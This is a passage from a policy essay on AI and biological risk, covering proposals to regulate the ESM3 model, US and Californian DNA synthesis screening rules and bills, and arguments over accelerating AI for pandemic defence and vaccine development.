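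They suggest several remedies. The quickest would be for the Commission to read "generality" broadly and designate ESM3 itself, and it could rewrite its guidelines on its own. EU legislators could also amend the Act so that a specialised model can directly count as a systemic risk, which would be slow but more robust. Finally, the EU could add biological models to its list of dual-use exports.

The case that ESM3 is dangerous enough to need this is weaker than the legal analysis. Qureshi and colleagues judge that it could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, but they acknowledge that they base this on the model's documentation and their own judgement. Nobody measured whether ESM3 helps people carry out any of these steps. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* reached the opposite conclusion about such tools.

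A duty to test ESM3 and publish the results would hinder vaccine researchers very little. Restricting access, which Qureshi and colleagues call a typical way to reduce the risk, would hinder them more. Laboratories that now run the free version privately might have to apply for permission or send unpublished vaccine designs through a company's servers. Copies already downloaded would keep working for both scientists and attackers, so most of the burden would fall on users of later models. Under export controls, a European laboratory might also need a licence before sharing a model with vaccine researchers in Africa or Asia during an outbreak.

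## Screening synthetic DNA instead of restricting models

An AI-designed virus is only a text file until somebody makes its DNA. Most laboratories order long stretches of DNA from specialist companies. DNA synthesis screening checks these orders, so it applies equally to a design from a frontier model, a free biological model or an old scientific paper. Much of its political appeal is that it doesn't restrict any AI model.

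### From order to shipment

To order synthetic DNA, a customer uploads a sequence and gives a name, an institution and a delivery address. Software compares the sequence with a list of "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Under the 2024 federal framework, suppliers checked orders in windows of 200 nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *6 Key Actions for Compliance* (2025). They could choose their own software and could clear a sequence that matched the list but posed no known risk.

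The supplier also has to find out who is buying. If the software flags an order, employees check whether the customer works where they claim to and has a plausible reason to want the sequence, as a vaccine laboratory often does. The company then ships the order, refuses it or reports it to the authorities. US health department guidance, described in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, also recommends that everyone involved keep records when a sequence of concern is transferred.

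A DNA supplier has more information than a chatbot's filter. It has the exact sequence and a delivery address, and it can phone the customer before deciding whether to fill the order. A false alarm usually delays a legitimate scientist. By contrast, when Anthropic launched Fable 5, its filter sent most biology questions to an older model regardless of who asked.

Screening software has more trouble with sequences unlike anything on its list. In October 2025 a Microsoft-led team reported in *Science* that AI-designed proteins exposed gaps in the software, which its makers then patched (the collaboration is summarised by Decoding Bio). More patches will probably be necessary. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) say that AI agents may already have made many current screening methods inadequate unless they are patched, and that screening could one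 day be less robust than they had hoped. They work for Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds DNA screening, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate screening's weaknesses.

### A barrier that does not depend on the model

In the earlier invented plot with four barriers, AI raised the chance of success from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. If better screening then cut the chance of obtaining materials from one in ten to one in a hundred, the overall chance would return to one in 10,000 without any change to the AI model. But if the attacker could easily find a supplier that doesn't screen, the chance would stay at one in 1,000.

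People who disagree about AI can want DNA synthesis screening for different reasons. Stronger screening lowers the marginal risk of a new open-weight model, which makes its release easier for supporters to defend. People who want faster AI development can point to screening as an alternative to restricting models. Those who want a slowdown can also support it, because screening would still be useful if a slowdown failed or came too late.

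People who think chatbots add nothing to the danger can still support screening, because concern about misuse of synthetic DNA is much older than chatbots. After scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002, private organisations began taking steps against misuse (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*).

### The open letter of June 2026

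These groups came together in the open letter on DNA screening, which the Foundation for American Innovation published in early June 2026. The foundation, a conservative-leaning think tank, organised the letter with the Institute for Progress, according to *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB, 2026), which advises Congress, counted 69 initial signatories.

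The signatories include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. Executives of Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, which make synthetic DNA and would have to obey the resulting law, also signed. So did Sayash Kapoor, who found only thin evidence that open models add to biological risk; the head of policy at EleutherAI, a group that publishes open models; and Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of the technology industry.

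They ask Congress to require screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA and by manufacturers of the machines that make it. They also want suppliers to keep records of orders, so that investigators can trace a threat that gets past screening. They expect the risk of being traced to deter some attackers. They write that Congress should act "this session" and that states should consider requirements based on existing federal and industry guidelines.

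The letter contains no proposals for AI developers, such as testing models, filtering their answers or limiting their release. These signatures would have been much harder to collect if it did. A signature shows support for DNA screening but is little guide to what other measures the signer would accept. Amodei, for example, signed the letter in the same month that he proposed letting the government block dangerous models.

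The signatories write that support for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI. This is true of the basic case, which scientists and governments have made for decades, but not of the case for urgency. The signatories justify acting this session by the pace of technological change, and their main example is AI that outperforms virologists on questions about laboratory work. Someone who thinks AI changes nothing could still want compulsory screening, but would have less reason to hurry.

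### From a voluntary consortium to a federal policy

DNA companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to develop and apply voluntary safeguards. A company that screens orders pays for software and staff and turns some customers away. Because screening is voluntary, a competitor can skip it, save the money, and take those orders.

The Biden administration used federal research money to change this. Following the president's 2023 order on AI, the White House published the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (DNA and RNA are both nucleic acids) on 29 April 2024. It required recipients of federal life-science funding to use suppliers that screen, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Suppliers attested to their own compliance. The requirement for funded scientists was due to start on 26 April 2025, according to Johns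 Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*.

Nine days after that date, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research", which gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. On 24 June 2026, Ossoff (2026), a Democratic senator from Georgia, wrote to the White House science office that more than 400 days had passed and it was still unclear whether a new framework existed. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

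For 18 months, the government had a framework that it had already said it would change, so suppliers had little reason to spend money on meeting it. Early in the delay, Americans for Responsible Innovation had warned in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that "policy whiplash" between administrations could weaken the market incentive to screen. It argued that Congress should therefore put the requirement into law.

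### What the November policy requires

The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening requires anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another institution, to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The same applies to benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the laboratory. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

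The largest change is that federal agencies will check the suppliers. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, verify the screening software, and test whether software and suppliers catch dangerous orders. The health department, with the agriculture department, will keep a public list of Adherent Suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University who signed the June letter, considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, as 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The United States issues new rules on synthetic DNA").

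New benchtop machines will have to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that this does not cover the many machines already in laboratories. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy those machines back.

The penalties fall mainly on buyers. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The government can also pursue violators under the False Claims Act, which prohibits defrauding the government. Universities have a lot to lose, so the penalties should make their purchasing offices careful, but they don't affect buyers who have never had a federal grant.

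### Buyers without federal money

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can use any supplier. The policy's drafters hope to encourage screening of all orders, but NTI notes that they included no way to do so. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, hopes that suppliers will respond by screening everyone. Companies with both federally funded and other customers seem fairly likely to extend the sequence check to all orders, because running software they already use on more orders costs little. They may be slower to extend customer checks, which take employees' time for each new account.

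California has closed part of this gap. *AB 1864* (GovBuddy, 2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, bars companies from making synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in the state, or selling them to anyone there, unless they follow the 2024 federal framework. The law applies regardless of who funds the buyer, and it requires companies to do what they only "should" do under the framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for each day of a violation.

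California's law specifies the September 2024 version of the framework, and legislators must vote to adopt any successor. Five weeks after Newsom signed the law, the White House replaced that framework. A supplier may now have to attest publicly that it follows the old federal rules to serve Californian customers, while seeking certification under the new ones to serve scientists with federal grants. The state also relies on suppliers' own attestations, the weakness that the November policy was meant to correct. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, published in *The Scientist*, had warned of a patchwork of state rules, though it also credited California for acting. New York could add to that patchwork, since its Assembly passed a screening bill in March 2026 and sent it to the state Senate, according to PolicyRisk's *Relates to the operation of gene synthesis providers*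 (2026).

### The two bills in Congress

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741; U.S. Congress, 2026) on 29 January 2026. The bill would cover every company, foreign or domestic, that makes synthetic DNA and sells it to people in the United States, as well as sellers of synthesis machines. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules and would update them at least every two years. Auditors would check suppliers and send them test orders at random intervals. The attorney general could sue a company that broke the rules for up to $750,000, or an individual for up to $500,000.

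A DNA supplier sees only its own orders, so it may miss a danger that appears only when those orders are combined with orders placed elsewhere. S. 3741 would create a confidential system for comparing suspicious orders across companies. The bill would also use biological AI for screening by having NIST develop models that predict what a genetic sequence does, to help identify new sequences of concern.

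To limit the burden on scientists, suppliers could offer faster review to universities and other institutions with a good record, and the rules would exempt customers from checks on clearly harmless products. The June signatories wanted a requirement to keep records of orders. The bill does not explicitly include one, though auditors would presumably need the records and the Commerce Department might add the requirement.

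H.R. 10197 was introduced in the House on 31 August 2026 and referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Its official title, given in PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026), refers to nucleic acid synthesis in "interstate and foreign commerce", which suggests that the bill is also meant to cover American exports. S. 3741 would not cover an American company that sold only to customers abroad. NTI sees strengths in both bills and wants their sponsors to combine them into one that covers every supplier, whether its customers are American or foreign. Both bills were still pending in mid-November.

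| | National policy, November 2026 | S. 3741 | California's AB 1864 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Recipients of federal life-science funding | All buyers in the United States | All buyers in California |
| Check on suppliers | NIST verifies software and tests suppliers | Audits and random test orders | Suppliers' own attestations |
| Main penalty | Loss of funding, for up to five years | Up to $750,000 for a company | Up to $5,000 a day |
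| Status | Full effect in October 2027 | In a Senate committee | Signed in September 2026 |

### A cheap safeguard or a transferred burden?

The letter's signatories call screening one of the best understood and least disruptive biosecurity measures available. It is less disruptive than restricting models because many large suppliers already screen, most customers have nothing to explain, and nobody loses access to an AI model. Christine Wormuth, who runs the Nuclear Threat Initiative, called compulsory screening a "practical, effective solution" when she explained why she had signed.

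The effectiveness of screening is hard to establish because biological attacks are too rare for anyone to count the ones it prevents. The evidence has to come from tests of software and suppliers. Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030 give some idea of how much screening still needs to improve. Monrad and colleagues want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even if they reach the first goal, nearly a fifth of suppliers might still not screen both.

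Screening also has gaps. Gronvall notes that American rules do not apply abroad and that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it from a supplier. Synthetic DNA is only one part of the biological supply chain, and Sentinel Bio has begun a programme on other parts, including contract laboratories and stocks of live pathogens.

The less flattering reading is that AI companies are shifting the burden of managing a danger they are increasing onto others. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes the executives as asking for safeguards against a threat "that their own technology has helped create", and Legis1 notes that the letter places responsibility on DNA synthesis companies. OpenAI has endorsed S. 3741, and so has Google DeepMind, according to NSCEB's August newsletter. The companies give up almost nothing by supporting the bill, and if it passes, legislators may feel less need to regulate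 AI models.

But companies that would bear the cost also support the bill, including Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks, according to Senator Cotton's office. Twist already screens, so a law would mostly impose new costs on competitors that don't. Their support makes it odd to describe the bill as a burden that AI companies are forcing on an unwilling industry. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that universal screening would be good for the industry.

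The manufacturers' enthusiasm raises a different concern, that rules a large supplier can easily afford may be expensive for a small one. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself, among the risks. *AI CEOs Back DNA Rules to Limit AI-Aided Bioweapons Risk* (Improve the News, 2026) summarises a critical view that the biggest AI companies are trying to lock in costs that would crush smaller competitors. That accusation makes little sense against AI companies, which don't compete with small DNA suppliers, but it is more plausible against the large DNA manufacturers. Free screening software and the technical help that S. 3741 offers suppliers would reduce the problem.

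Screening does shift the burden to another industry, but that is a poor reason to reject it. AI companies could help pay for it if the unfairness matters. The stronger objection is to treating screening as a substitute for safeguards on models. Screening may catch an attacker who already knows what to order, whom a model's refusal would not stop, but it cannot prevent an attack that needs no synthetic DNA. The Belfer Center identifies both the lack of binding rules for all DNA suppliers and the reliance on AI companies' voluntary restraint as gaps. Anthropic has asked for laws on both, so at least one of the letter's signatories is not supporting DNA rules in exchange for avoiding rules on AI companies.

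### Why agreement has not produced a law

Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation called compulsory screening "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial" when the letter came out. Congress had already failed to pass it once. A 2023 House bill to require screening rules for all suppliers stopped at a subcommittee three days after its introduction, according to Congress Docket. In spring 2026, Klobuchar was the only co-sponsor of S. 3741, and AIP's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) listed no action on the bill since its introduction.

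People who agree on screening may still disagree about whether to require it. The DNA bill that has advanced furthest, H.R. 3029, would have NIST support voluntary standards and would not oblige suppliers to do anything. The House Science Committee's summary of the bill, *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, says that it strengthens biosecurity "without regulation". The House passed it in July 2026, and it went to the Senate on 21 July. BillTrack50 puts its funding for NIST at $5 million a year for five years.

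That money would still be useful, because the November policy gives NIST most of the work but makes its duties "subject to the availability of funding". Endy doubts that this funding is assured, and NIST has less than a year to write standards and verify software before the policy takes full effect. Passing H.R. 3029 would help the existing policy work but would not extend that policy to private buyers.

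Responsibility is also scattered, which gives more agencies and congressional committees a chance to delay a bill. The 2023 bill gave the job to the health department, S. 3741 gives it to Commerce, and the November policy divides it among NIST, the health and agriculture departments and federal law enforcement. The sponsors of S. 3741 blame slow policymaking on the number of agencies involved, and describe screening as a stopgap until the government has a broader biosecurity strategy.

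The lack of organised opposition may help less than expected. Few voters demand a bill that prevents a rare disaster, and a busy legislature can postpone it without anyone noticing. The November policy may even make postponement easier, because members of Congress can now say that the government has acted.

California shows that legislators can agree on DNA synthesis screening. Its Assembly gave final approval to AB 1864 by 77 votes to none, five months after the first committee hearing. The bill moved quickly partly because it borrowed a federal text instead of settling what the standards should be. Congress would have to settle them itself or hand the task to an agency. Little time remains to pass S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 in the current Congress, and NTI is already aiming for a combined bill early in the next one.

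## Speeding up AI for pandemic defence

DNA screening cannot stop a virus that jumps from animals to people, and it may miss an attacker's order. Once an outbreak begins, the death toll depends on how quickly people notice it, slow its spread, and make vaccines and drugs. AI could help with each, so many people who take biological threats seriously want more AI for pandemic defence, or more AI in general.

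Advocates of faster AI development often combine three claims that need different evidence. The first and broadest is that faster progress in AI generally makes people safer from pandemics. The second, narrower claim is that governments and companies should speed up protective uses in particular. The third is that any delay to AI leads to more deaths.

### From Andreessen to defensive acceleration

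Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) makes the broadest claim, that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, lists pandemics among the common causes of death that AI can fix. He calls deaths that AI could have prevented had it existed "a form of murder". As evidence, he points out that people invented vaccines in response to pandemics. That is a good argument for developing vaccines, but it doesn't show that speeding up every kind of AI would help.

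Fortune (2023) replied to Andreessen by asking whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in medicine, and by raising the lives that AI could end. The reply is only partly right, because slowing the most capable general models would delay some medical uses whether or not supporters of a slowdown wanted that. But Andreessen does leave out the deaths AI could cause. Suppose, with invented figures, that a year's progress in AI would save 100,000 lives annually through better medicine, but would add one percentage point to the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills ten million people. The added risk is 100,000 expected deaths a year, which cancels the gain. Delaying that progress would postpone both the benefit and the danger, so it would save lives only if people used the time to reduce the danger.

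Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, responded to Andreessen a month later in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He agrees that delay does harm and blames regulators for holding up COVID-19 tests and vaccines. But he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. He wants to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, which he calls "d/acc", or defensive acceleration. The "d" also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential, since he distrusts plans that give a small group great power. For pandemics he recommends air filters, cheap tests, wastewater monitoring and openly shared vaccine designs. He hopes the world could one day detect an outbreak and give people a nasal-spray vaccine "all within a month".

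Most of these defences don't depend on better chatbots. In a follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042. Instructions for making a vaccine are due within weeks, but the outbreak dies out in two months mainly because buildings already filter their air and enough people wear masks or stay at home when a test indicates they should. In the story, AI is a personal assistant that suggests well-ventilated places to go.

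Buterin writes that the most compelling criticism of his first essay came from people who work on AI safety. They told him that dangerous AI might arrive within a few years, long before the world could build such defences, so the world would also need to slow the dangerous technology. In reply, he favours making users, and perhaps developers, legally liable for harm. If that proved inadequate, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. He was thinking more of superintelligent AI than of biology, but his answer shows that someone can support defensive acceleration and also want a way to slow AI development.

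OpenAI adopted the phrase in May 2026. Its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced access to GPT-Rosalind, a life-science research model, for vetted developers and US government partners, because frontier AI "should meaningfully advantage those defenders". Six days later, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) set out OpenAI's wider plan covering vaccines and drugs, early warning, and diagnosis. The company wants trusted institutions to build defences before less responsible people can use similar abilities for harm. It reserves the right to withdraw access and excludes experiments that make pathogens more dangerous.

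OpenAI's programme therefore speeds up defence by restricting who can use a model. Andreessen's position is very different, although both suit a company that sells AI. OpenAI is also more cautious than Andreessen about what software can achieve, noting in its plan that "biology is physical" and that progress depends on laboratories, factories and hospitals.

### An outbreak that doubles every ten days

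A simple calculation shows why people care so much about speed. Suppose 100 people have a new disease on the day scientists identify it, and the number of cases doubles every ten days. There will be about 102,000 cases after 100 days and about 105 million after 200. The calculation leaves out immunity and changes in people's behaviour, so it eventually gives impossible results, with more cases than the world's population before day 270.

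If cases double every ten days, a vaccine that is ready ten days sooner arrives when there are half as many cases. But the same arithmetic applies to other defences. If scientists identify the outbreak when it has 25 cases instead of 100, they gain 20 days. If masks and cleaner air slow the spread so that cases double every 20 days, an outbreak that starts with 100 cases will reach about 102,000 by day 200 instead of 105 million. Vaccine makers would then have twice as long before the outbreak reaches any given size.

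An outbreak can keep growing after a vaccine is authorised. If it takes another 50 days to make the doses and vaccinate enough people to change the course of the outbreak, the 102,000 cases on day 100 become 3.3 million.

### Where the eleven months went

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine shows how much of the development time AI might save. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and its US government partners settled on a vaccine design two days later. US regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, a little over 11 months after the genome came out.

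| Stage of Moderna's vaccine | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 11–13 January | 2 |
| Making and checking the first trial doses | 13 January–16 March | 63 |
| Early trials of safety and dose | 16 March–27 July | 133 |
| Large trial, up to its first result | 27 July–16 November | 112 |
| Final data and official review | 16 November–18 December | 32 |
| Total | | 342 |

Design took less than 1% of the time. An AI that produced a perfect design in a second would have saved two days, enough to reduce cases in the outbreak above by about 13%. That reduction is worthwhile, but it would not have changed the course of the pandemic.

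The two-day figure is also a little misleading, because researchers had already spent years studying related coronaviruses and developing the mRNA method that Moderna used. Designing a vaccine for a virus that nobody had prepared for could take much longer, so AI could save more time. An AI-designed vaccine might also be more likely to work. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) cites a figure that 90% of drug candidates fail in clinical trials. A team whose first vaccine fails may lose months, so a better first design could save far more time than the design stage takes.

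Trials took 245 days, or 72% of the total. Computers can help choose doses, recruit volunteers and analyse results, but they can't make a human body develop immunity faster. In the large trial, about 30,000 volunteers received either the vaccine or a placebo, and researchers also had to wait until enough of them caught COVID-19 in daily life. The first result came after 95 cases, 90 of them in the placebo group.

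One way to avoid the wait is a challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers under medical supervision. In Complex Systems' *The future of pandemic preparedness, with Joshua Morrison*, Morrison says his group, 1Day Sooner, promoted such trials in 2020 and about 40,000 people from 165 countries signed up. But a challenge trial is much harder to justify for a disease that often kills healthy young adults and has no treatment, and an attacker might choose that kind.

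Manufacturing doesn't have its own row in the table because much of it happened alongside the trials. Governments paid companies to build production lines and make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Even so, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose by the end of 2021, and designing the vaccines faster would not have helped those who were waiting for doses to be manufactured.

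### A vaccine in 100 days

In 2021 the Group of Seven (G7) governments backed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have vaccines ready for initial authorisation and large-scale production within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, leads much of the mission's vaccine work.

On Moderna's timeline, that would mean cutting 242 days. Eliminating the design stage and the last stage would save only 34 days. Preparing the first trial doses and running the trials, which took 308 days, would have to fit into 100.

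The mission's supporters hope to achieve this mainly by doing more of the work before an outbreak. Scientists can develop a prototype vaccine for each virus family that seems likely to cause a pandemic, test it in people and agree with regulators on what further evidence the regulators would need. When a new virus from one of these families appears, developers can adapt a vaccine whose safety and dose they already understand. Hospitals with standing trial teams can begin recruiting participants immediately.

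AI could help more with developing prototype vaccines before an outbreak than with designing a vaccine during one. Researchers have many virus families to prepare for and little commercial reason to do so, and a model that proposes good prototypes at low cost would let them cover more. But each prototype still needs laboratory tests, trial volunteers and money. If AI produces 30 promising candidates a year and laboratories and clinics can test only ten, 20 will go untested that year.

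As AI makes design easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and manufacture. This seriously weakens the claim that any delay to AI leads to more deaths in a pandemic. A year without better models would not add a year to a vaccine's development, because developers could still use existing models and trials would take as long as before. The claim would be stronger if AI shortened trials or found treatments that people would never have found alone. It is also stronger for diseases such as cancer, which kill many people every year, so an earlier cure would save lives even if it still took years to reach patients.

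### More regulation for AI, less for medicine

In the same June 2026 essay in which he proposed compulsory testing of frontier models, Amodei argued that regulators should make it easier to approve medicines. He thinks governments are likely to do too little about AI's dangers, because they appear quickly and nobody has experience of handling them, but that medicine has the opposite problem. Drug regulators built their procedures on the assumption that most candidates don't work and many are unsafe. He argues that if AI produces many more and better candidates, those procedures will "simply jam or overload".

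He wants agencies to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting an AI prediction in place of a slow experiment. His examples include predicting whether a drug is poisonous, how it moves through the body and which dose to use. Researchers might also use existing patient data as a comparison group, so that a trial needs fewer volunteers. He mentions only briefly that these reforms may help with biodefence.

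The two halves of his argument are consistent. He judges each set of rules by the mistake it is more likely to cause, and a person can reasonably think that one kind of product gets too little scrutiny and another too much. He has a commercial interest in part of the conclusion, since Anthropic sells AI to drug developers, but Anthropic would also have to submit to the tests he proposes for AI.

His reforms would have helped less with a COVID-19 vaccine than his general figure of seven or eight years suggests, because regulators had already shortened the process drastically. Moderna applied for authorisation on 30 November 2020 and received it 18 days later. Better predictions of toxicity and dose could have saved some of the 196 days before the large trial began. Using old data as a comparison group in that trial would have been risky, because the chance of catching a new disease varies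 by week and by town.

Vaccines also need unusually strong evidence of safety because healthy people take them. If a vaccine seriously harms one person in 100,000, a trial that gives it to 15,000 people would most likely include no such case, but giving it to a billion people would seriously harm 10,000. That harm might be easy to accept during a deadly pandemic, but it would still damage public trust if officials had relied on a computer prediction that turned out to be wrong.

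The reforms look more useful between pandemics, when there is no emergency to justify a faster process than the ordinary one for a prototype vaccine or a drug that works against a whole family of viruses. If approval takes three years instead of eight, the product is more likely to be available when a pandemic starts. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a summary of an analysis by RAND researchers, also recommends faster review of vaccines and treatments so that defenders can keep up with attackers.

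### Can defence win?

Those RAND researchers concluded that biology currently favours the attacker. Defenders still have more resources, but the researchers thought this advantage might shrink as technology became cheaper. Amodei agrees that attackers have a strong advantage, and gives this as a reason severe biological risks may be harder to manage than hacking.

Attackers have an advantage partly because they choose when to act and need to succeed only once, while defenders have to be ready all the time. If a defence stops 95% of serious attempts, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts gets through is about 64%. Raising the success rate to 99% reduces that chance to about 18%, so improving a defence that already works well can still be very valuable.

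The other part is distribution. A contagious virus copies itself and spreads without further effort from whoever released it, but people have to manufacture each dose of vaccine, keep it cold, deliver it and persuade someone to take it. Distribution is much easier in computer security, where a company can send the same fix to a billion devices within days.

Attackers can also skip the slowest steps in medicine, since they don't need regulatory approval, safety trials or public trust. If general AI progress speeds up design equally for everyone, attackers may gain more than defenders, whose delays mostly have other causes. This is the main weakness in the claim that faster AI of every kind makes people safer. It also applies to OpenAI's plan to give defenders a head start. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to 12 months, defenders have roughly that long before an attacker can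 download a model with similar abilities, while Moderna's vaccine, one of the fastest in history, took 11 months.

But the attacker's advantage is easy to exaggerate. Attackers also have to get through several stages, and defenders may need to stop them at only one. An attempt that gets through may still cause far less harm than the attacker wanted, for instance if health officials find the outbreak while it is small. Defenders can also work openly, in large numbers and with much better equipment, all advantages that Aum Shinrikyo lacked.

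Some defences avoid the race because they work against many pathogens. *The four pillars* argues that the Soviet weapons programme tried too many kinds of modification for anyone to prepare for each separately. It recommends protective equipment, buildings that block or kill airborne pathogens, early-warning systems that don't target specific pathogens, and rapid vaccines and drugs. *Resilience in the age of AI*, a statement by the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind OpenAI, also prioritises "pathogen-agnostic" defences.

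Respirators and air filters also have the advantage that they can't help an attacker design anything. AI models that predict how a virus will evade immunity are harder to classify as defensive or offensive, since both vaccine designers and attackers could use them. Buterin admits that some technologies will be both. Defensive acceleration is therefore more convincing as a reason to build filters, sensors and factories than as a reason to release a more capable biology model.

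These measures help only if they are in place before an attack, so somebody has to pay for installing filters and stockpiling masks in years when nothing happens. Cleaner air is easier to justify than a stockpile that may expire unused, because it also prevents some ordinary infections.

### Plans from Harvard, the Biodefense Commission and RAND

Several American groups published defence plans in 2026. The most detailed is the Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience*, which Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall and Michael McQuade published on 18 August. They argue that if a country can detect, trace and contain an outbreak quickly, enemies will have less reason to start one.

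Their recommendations cover most of the delays in the COVID-19 timeline:

- a national monitoring system that tests wastewater and reads the genetic material of whatever it finds, with a trust fund to keep it running between emergencies
- a reserve of private laboratories, computing power and factories that the government could call on in an emergency, modelled on the arrangement that gives the Pentagon access to commercial aircraft
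- a National Clinical Trials Emergency Authority, and standing trial teams in major hospitals
- prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause an epidemic or threaten national security

Sherwood-Randall and McQuade also want compulsory DNA screening and compulsory biosecurity tests of advanced AI models before release. They don't present better defence as an alternative to restricting models. They acknowledge that regulation has costs, and would give compliant companies tax credits, preference in government purchasing and some protection from lawsuits.

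Resilience could plausibly deter a government that weighs what it would gain from an attack. It is less likely to deter a small group that wants to cause panic or doesn't care about the result, and such a group may also know little about a country's hospitals. Resilience would still limit the damage the group could do, so the plan doesn't depend on deterring everyone.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) made AI the sixteenth technology priority in a programme the commission first published in 2021. The commission calls for investment in AI to detect unusual patterns of disease in people, animals and plants, help find drugs, and trace the origins of pathogens. It also wants secure facilities for testing frontier, open-weight and specialised biological models before release. The update does not include a budget.

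The commission's account of the threat is somewhat one-sided. It cites trials in which people with modest scientific training wrote much better plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a frontier model, but it doesn't mention the Active Site trial, which found that models gave no clear advantage in the laboratory. Natural outbreaks alone would justify much of the proposed improvement in disease surveillance, even if AI helps attackers less than the commission suggests.

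*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten RAND role-play exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus that causes a global pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important need.

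They disagreed about much else, including whether AI transforms the biological threat or merely adds to it, and whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Their recommendations depended heavily on their answers to these questions. Their agreement on early warning is useful because they held different views of AI. But the scenario began with a virus already spreading, which probably made detection look more urgent than prevention. An exercise also can't show whether a surveillance system would work.

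*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes a separate RAND report from August that combines preparedness with controls on materials, biological data and AI tools. The RAND report's lead author, Steph Guerra, told Owens that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Guerra wants large public projects to produce the data needed to cure diseases, with access to the most dangerous datasets limited to legitimate scientists.

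Companies already limit access in a similar way. According to Owens, Anthropic announced in August that Claude had designed proteins that attach to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs, but the company did not offer these abilities to the public in its most capable model.

### What governments and companies have funded

The largest new commitment is in the UK, where the government announced £100 million on 24 October 2026 for an AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab is an independent nonprofit that will start by looking for new biological threats and speeding up work on vaccines and treatments. OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million between them, according to *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). The British medicines regulator will work with the lab on rules for AI-designed medicines, which is close to what Amodei had asked for.

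The companies are contributing computing, credits for their models, access and technical help, but no cash. These contributions are useful to a research team, mostly for design and analysis, but the lab can't use them to pay for trial volunteers, a production line or a network of wastewater sensors. If the bottleneck is in testing and manufacture, the government's £100 million may matter more than the companies' larger contribution. The announcement gave no start date, director, location or number of years that the money has to last. Neither of the lab's first two tasks involves restricting AI models.

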